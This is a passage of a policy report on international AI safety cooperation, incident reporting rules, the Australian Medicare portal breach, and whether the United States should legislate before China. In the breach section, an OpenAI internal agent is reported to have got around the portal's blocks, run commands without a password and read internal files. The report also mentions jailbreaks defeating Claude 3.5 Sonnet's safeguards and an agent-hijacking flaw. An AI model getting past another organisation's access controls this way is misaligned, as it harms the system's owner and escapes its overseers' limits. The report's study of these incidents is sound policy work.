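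### Joint tests, the institutes' network and the Hiroshima reports

The closest technical cooperation is between the American CAISI and the British AISI. Their predecessors signed an agreement in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 cyber challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent. The institutes also found that publicly known jailbreaks could usually defeat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards.

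In 2025 CAISI and its British counterpart helped OpenAI find flaws in its products. CAISI's engineers discovered two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. The British team reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence that they could restrain a developer, because OpenAI had invited the tests and wanted to fix the flaws.

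A wider group began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its first joint exercise, the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, languages and factual errors. A later exercise tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises were mainly practice in running comparable tests, and the network did not use them to decide whether any model was safe to release.

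In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Both Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The new name describes the narrower purpose of improving the science of testing. Governments can share that purpose even when they disagree about regulation. The network does not require members to warn each other about a dangerous model.

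In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct through its Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing for risks before release and sharing information about incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round. The answers make companies easier to compare, but no one independently checks them. Because they are collected only periodically, they also can't be used to warn others about an incident in progress.

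### The American position at the summits

The Trump administration has supported joint technical work while opposing international rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and criticized Europe's approach. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also declined, but its complaint was that the text was too vague on global governance and said too little about national security.

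At the India summit in February 2026, the United States joined dozens of countries in endorsing a nonbinding declaration. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions are compatible because the declaration created no authority over American companies.

CAISI has to represent both sides of this policy. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore works with the EU on test methods while the department opposes the kind of rules those tests might support. When CAISI advises against a particular test, foreign officials may wonder which role it is playing. But an administration that distrusts foreign regulators may be more willing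 to keep funding cooperation if it thinks the work also protects American companies.

### The Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia tested whether these channels would give an ally timely warning. In June 2026 OpenAI was researching medical spending with an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use the portal to look up aggregated figures.

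When the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, "the AI agent found a way around those blocks," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

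Emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November show how long the news took to reach the people who needed it.

| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing billions of past runs |
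| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and national cyber officials learn of it |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese announces the breach |

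OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had informed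 more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

Albanese and Marles both called the direct damage minor. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing Australian law. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The political effect of the breach was much larger. In December 2025 Australia abandoned earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute that could only advise, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The government reversed course in July 2026, before it knew of the breach, and announced that it would legislate national AI standards. The breach then shaped the content of those standards. On 10 November ministers announced plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber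 incidents "rapidly". The government is also considering making it an offense to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The details of Australia's proposed law could still change before it reaches parliament in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, which is weaker than the requirement in its headline.

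### Would a reporting duty have warned Australia sooner?

No American law in force in 2026 would clearly have required OpenAI to report this breach to anyone. Nobody was hurt, so the breach would not count as a loss of control under SB 53, and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The table shows when a report would have been due under several rules, counting from 12 August, if each rule had been in force and had applied.

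| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline | Who would have received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 | Probably not, since they use the same definition | 15 August | State offices |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Possibly, as a loss of control | 15 August | Commerce Department |
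| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, since the model was unreleased and the harm was small | 17 August, if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| Australia's planned law | Probably | Not yet set | Australian authorities |

The FRONTIER Act is the American measure most likely to have covered the incident, because it does not require an injury, though OpenAI could have disputed that it lost control. Even if the Act applied, the report would have gone to Washington, where an official would have had to decide to contact the Australian government. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government but does not list foreign governments.

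OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 that fits the Medicare case better. In Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asks the state to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover models in training or under evaluation. The state would also need to require developers to tell the victim, because they could otherwise monitor without warning anyone.

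If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Faster detection could have saved up to twice as much time, because 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened those 54 days.

A deadline that runs from discovery may discourage a company from searching its old records. The search is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, they must track relevant information before a serious incident happens, because evidence is easily lost or overwritten.

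OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training. The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* reports that, shortly before the October hearing, the company alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI made it voluntarily after a scandal. Kwon told the hearing that the company would support mandatory disclosure, which would set the same expectations for every developer.

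### What sharing takes in practice

The Medicare warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but its AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear of the warning. A reporting duty would work better if each country named one office that answers at any hour and knows whom else to tell. This would cost little and would not require countries to agree on how to regulate AI.

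The countries would also need to agree on what to report. The "control incidents" in NIST's October guidance concern limits set by an agent's operator. The limits that failed in June belonged to Services Australia, so a company could argue that the term doesn't apply. Australia's recommendation is broader, covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", but a developer might count thousands of trivial errors as misaligned behavior. A workable common definition might be any case in which an agent gets past another organization's access controls without permission, even if it does no damage. Countries could then agree on which events to report while keeping their own deadlines and penalties. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has already published a template for serious incidents. Other governments could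 adapt it.

Governments need similar care when comparing test results. Suppose CAISI stops each attempt at a simulated cyberattack after 10 million tokens and sees 2 successes in 10, while AISI allows 100 million and sees 7. The two governments might think they disagree about how dangerous the model is when they have only given it different amounts of computation. To compare results, they would have to use the same saved version of the model, with the same tools, token budget and number of attempts, and treat cheating by the model the same way. They would also have to keep the test tasks out of developers' training data, which becomes harder as more institutes hold copies.

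OpenAI's email described an unfixed flaw that gave access to a government server. Services Australia needed the details immediately, but it was not safe to make them public until the agency fixed the flaw. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An agreed waiting period, long enough for repairs but with a fixed end, would limit the risk of early disclosure without letting either side bury the incident.

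Developers also need some assurance before they will report frankly to a foreign government. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. The United States could also let CAISI share a developer's test results with named allies under confidentiality rules, without asking the developer's permission each time. Results from the classified cyber test would be harder to share. American intelligence agencies have long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but the EU's AI Office, which has the strongest powers over the same models, is not part of them.

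## Should the United States legislate before other countries agree?

The United States could pass its own law on frontier models now, or wait until other countries, especially China, agree to similar rules. Supporters of acting first argue that a domestic law would make an international agreement easier to reach. Opponents reply that American companies would bear costs that their foreign rivals would not.

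### How a domestic law could lead to an agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out one possible sequence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would begin by requiring developers to submit a risk assessment before each frontier training run. Countries with similar rules would then harmonize them through an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Eventually, these countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. New chips overtake old ones within a few years, so a country could not escape the rules by stockpiling. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with US allies and without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to American export controls, and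 fears of Chinese espionage.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also assume that countries with advanced AI have begun to regulate it at home. The international body they propose would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. A country would qualify if its laws met a minimum standard and it had the capacity to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, the Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

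Governments often lack the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement. Trager and colleagues suggest making certification depend on each country writing trade restrictions into its own law, so that the penalty would apply by default. But if one or two major markets left, others might follow.

Without a federal law on frontier models, the United States would have trouble qualifying under this plan today. It would also struggle to make promises that other governments could rely on, because a new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with the one that imposed Biden's reporting duty. A statute is harder to undo. Allies can also read a statute and decide whether to accept reports made under it, which they cannot do with the unpublished review framework under Executive Order 14409.

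A statute could also give the government the power to carry out an international agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed that their developers would test hacking agents only on networks cut off from the internet. The President could sign the agreement, but no existing federal statute would clearly let him force American developers to comply.

However, domestic rules would not provide everything an international agreement needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a domestic regulator and a treaty verifier need substantially different things from controls built into chips. A domestic regulator can demand documents from a company and fine it for lying, but a treaty inspector has to consider that the government may be helping the company hide a training run.

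### Banks, CFCs and greenhouse gases

Bank regulation is the best precedent for acting first. When Mexico ran out of money to pay its foreign debts in August 1982, several large American banks turned out to have little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund more money, but demanded tighter control of the banks in return. The International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 gave regulators the power to set minimum capital levels and required officials to press other major banking countries to strengthen their own banks' capital.

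American banks then had a reason to want the same rule for everyone, because Japanese rivals with less capital could lend more cheaply. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common way to measure capital. Foreign banks did a lot of business in New York and London, so other governments could expect their banks to face the new standard there. In July 1988, regulators from 12 countries on the Basel Committee agreed that banks must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, with the rule applying in full by the end of 1992. To reach agreement, the committee accepted a looser definition of capital, which let Japanese banks count part of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings.

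The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is more mixed. In 1978, four years after two chemists first warned of the danger, US agencies banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays. Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps, but the European Community preferred to cap its capacity to produce CFCs. When treaty talks began, each side proposed its own domestic rule for the whole world. The talks stalled, and the treaty both sides signed in March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

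In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986, American manufacturers began supporting international limits on CFCs, partly because they expected new domestic limits that wouldn't apply to foreign competitors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine years after the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join.

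When banks and CFCs were regulated, companies that faced costs at home began to support rules abroad. But the CFC talks show that countries that legislate separately may become attached to incompatible rules. Europe and California already use different computing thresholds for frontier models, and each may want the other to change.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows what can happen when a president negotiates without domestic support. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also binding developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration accepted a target that December anyway and signed the protocol in 1998. It never asked the Senate for the 67 votes needed to ratify the treaty, and President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty in 2001.

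The Kyoto Protocol supports arguments both for and against legislating on AI before other countries agree. A domestic climate law passed before Kyoto would have shown other countries what the United States was willing to do. But the senators objected to Kyoto because competitors such as China and India would have faced no emissions limits, and they might have rejected a domestic law for the same reason.

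### How AI differs

Banks could raise more capital and manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, but no substitute exists for a more capable model. Governments also see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, so they have more to gain by staying out of an agreement or cheating on it.

The history of the biological weapons ban is a warning about cheating. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required him to, and governments agreed on a worldwide ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program. The treaty had no inspectors, and according to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against adding a system of checks in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears about inspectors in their data centers.

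Large training runs are easier to detect than a small laboratory. Belfield notes that they need expensive, visible buildings and huge amounts of electricity. Many of the steps in making the chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world, while each item of nuclear equipment that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the argument weakens if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less computing.

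Governments also have less time to reach an agreement on AI. American banks waited almost five years between the domestic law and the Basel agreement. If Congress passed an AI law in July 2027, an international agreement that took as long would arrive in early 2032. The nuclear agency's model inspection agreement took about 13 years from the agency's founding. This slow pace is a reason to begin early, but also to avoid a law that makes sense only if other countries soon follow.

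Companies might respond to a domestic law by lobbying to repeal it, as businesses did with Colorado's AI Act, rather than by asking for an international one. Banks and CFC manufacturers were more likely to seek common rules because they did not expect to escape the domestic ones.

### What acting first would cost

The most obvious cost is paperwork. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what companies spend on developing a model, but gives no estimate. A moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, so we can roughly estimate the effect by assuming a total of $5 million a year, including staff, lawyers and testing. The smallest developer that would count as large under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so compliance would add 1.5 percent. The smallest very large developer spends ten times as much, so even $20 million a year would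 add only 0.6 percent.

Safeguards can cost much more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds 20 percent to the computing it requires. At that rate, a company that spent $2 billion a year on computing and monitored a quarter of it would pay an extra $100 million a year. But the law would add only the costs that the company would not have chosen to pay anyway, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026 without a federal law requiring it.

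Opponents worry more that a law would help China catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the American lead is five months, and a new law slows American progress by 10 percent while Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in a little over four years. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American research and models, but nobody knows by how much.

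Whether legislating first would reduce the American lead in AI depends on which duties Congress chooses. A company can publish a framework or report an incident without stopping any research. A one-month review before each public release would delay sales, but the company could keep developing its next model during the review. A rule that made developers wait before training or internal use would be much more likely to reduce the lead.

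Some rules could protect the American lead in AI. A thief who copied an American model's weights could erase a lead of several months in a day. When Belfield wrote his paper in 2024, no company had reached even the third level (SL3) of RAND's five-level security scale. A duty to reach a higher level would cost American companies money, but it would help them protect models they had spent billions to build.

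Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This is closer to permission before release than anything in American federal law. However, the rules mainly control content, including political content, and they exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer could run risky tests on an internal model without breaking them. The rules weaken the claim that only American companies would face regulation, but they don't provide the same protection against catastrophic risk as the duties Congress is considering.

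Access to chips probably matters more to the race with China than the cost of audits. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H200, together they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. No single company would have had all the chips, and none of the chips had shipped by May. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, judging by these figures, a decision on export licenses could change the American lead far more than a requirement to publish a safety framework.

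### Models that American law can't easily reach

American regulators have some leverage over a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States. They have much less over a developer that publishes its model's weights abroad, because anyone in the United States can download a copy and the developer may have no American office, staff or bank account.

In the earlier example of novices who attack computer networks, good safeguards prevented 36 successful attacks a year. Suppose that an equally capable foreign model with open weights appears four to seven months later and the novices switch to it. The American safeguards would have prevented only 12 to 21 attacks by then.

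Defenders with early access could still use those months to fix flaws. If American companies keep their lead, each new model would bring another period of protection against its new abilities. The institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the period could be longer or shorter for biological weapons.

The availability of foreign open-weight models is a weaker objection to rules on training and testing. The breaches at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal came from American companies' own systems, before or outside any public release. A law requiring those companies to isolate and monitor their agents properly would reduce the risk of such breaches even if every Chinese developer ignored it.

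Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions that would put some pressure on countries that let companies publish dangerous models, but they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they would struggle to keep out a file that people can copy from a server in another country. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the system. If China were not among them, the most capable open-weight models might remain outside it.

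### What the talks with China have produced

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI without waiting for new domestic laws. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue".

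On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

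Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a significant promise, though neither country has an obvious way to check that the other is keeping it.

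A president can make that kind of promise without new legislation because he commands the armed forces. He has less control over private developers, and the incident channel depends on them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other.

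Suppose an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, copied some files and left without hurting anyone. The developer would have no clear legal duty to tell the federal government, so American officials might have nothing to send through the channel. If the hospital discovered the intrusion first, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A prompt warning could prevent that misunderstanding, and this is the clearest case of a domestic rule making an international arrangement work better. A law on incident reporting, narrower than the statute the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want, would be enough, as would a federal regulation if an existing law supported it.

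The two governments would also need to choose which incidents to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks unauthorized access by an autonomous agent is likely to trigger a report. That standard would cover far more cases. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but each government would have to reveal more about its companies' failures. Triolo also says whether the channel survives will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

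Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on under their present relationship. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Disputes over chips add to the difficulty. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

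### Agreeing to slow down

Some proposals go beyond sharing information and would limit the speed of development. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can invite evaluators on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Congress could remove that risk by permitting such agreements or by setting the same limit for every American developer, but neither measure would bind a Chinese company.

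Amodei's later suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor raises the same problem. If only American companies waited, and they made no progress in that time, a single wait would use up two to three months of a lead that may be only four to seven months. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but repeated waits could still eliminate the lead unless China adopted a similar rule.

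President Trump is unlikely to support such a limit, whether in a domestic law or an agreement with China. The Straits Times reports that he said at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration has been willing to agree to warnings and exchanges of testing methods, which do not require either country to slow down.

Congress could impose some of these duties now and make others depend on China. Incident reports, secure test environments and protection of model weights would reduce the risk from American companies whatever China did, so there is less reason to delay them until countries reach an agreement. The same law could include a mandatory wait that took effect only after the President certified that China had an equivalent rule and that American officials could verify it. That would protect the American lead,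 but a president who opposed any slowdown could block the wait by refusing to certify.

The wait could instead begin at once and lapse after two years if China had not adopted an equivalent rule. American developers would have a strong reason to press for an agreement, as the banks did in the 1980s. But China would know that it could end the American rule by doing nothing for two years.
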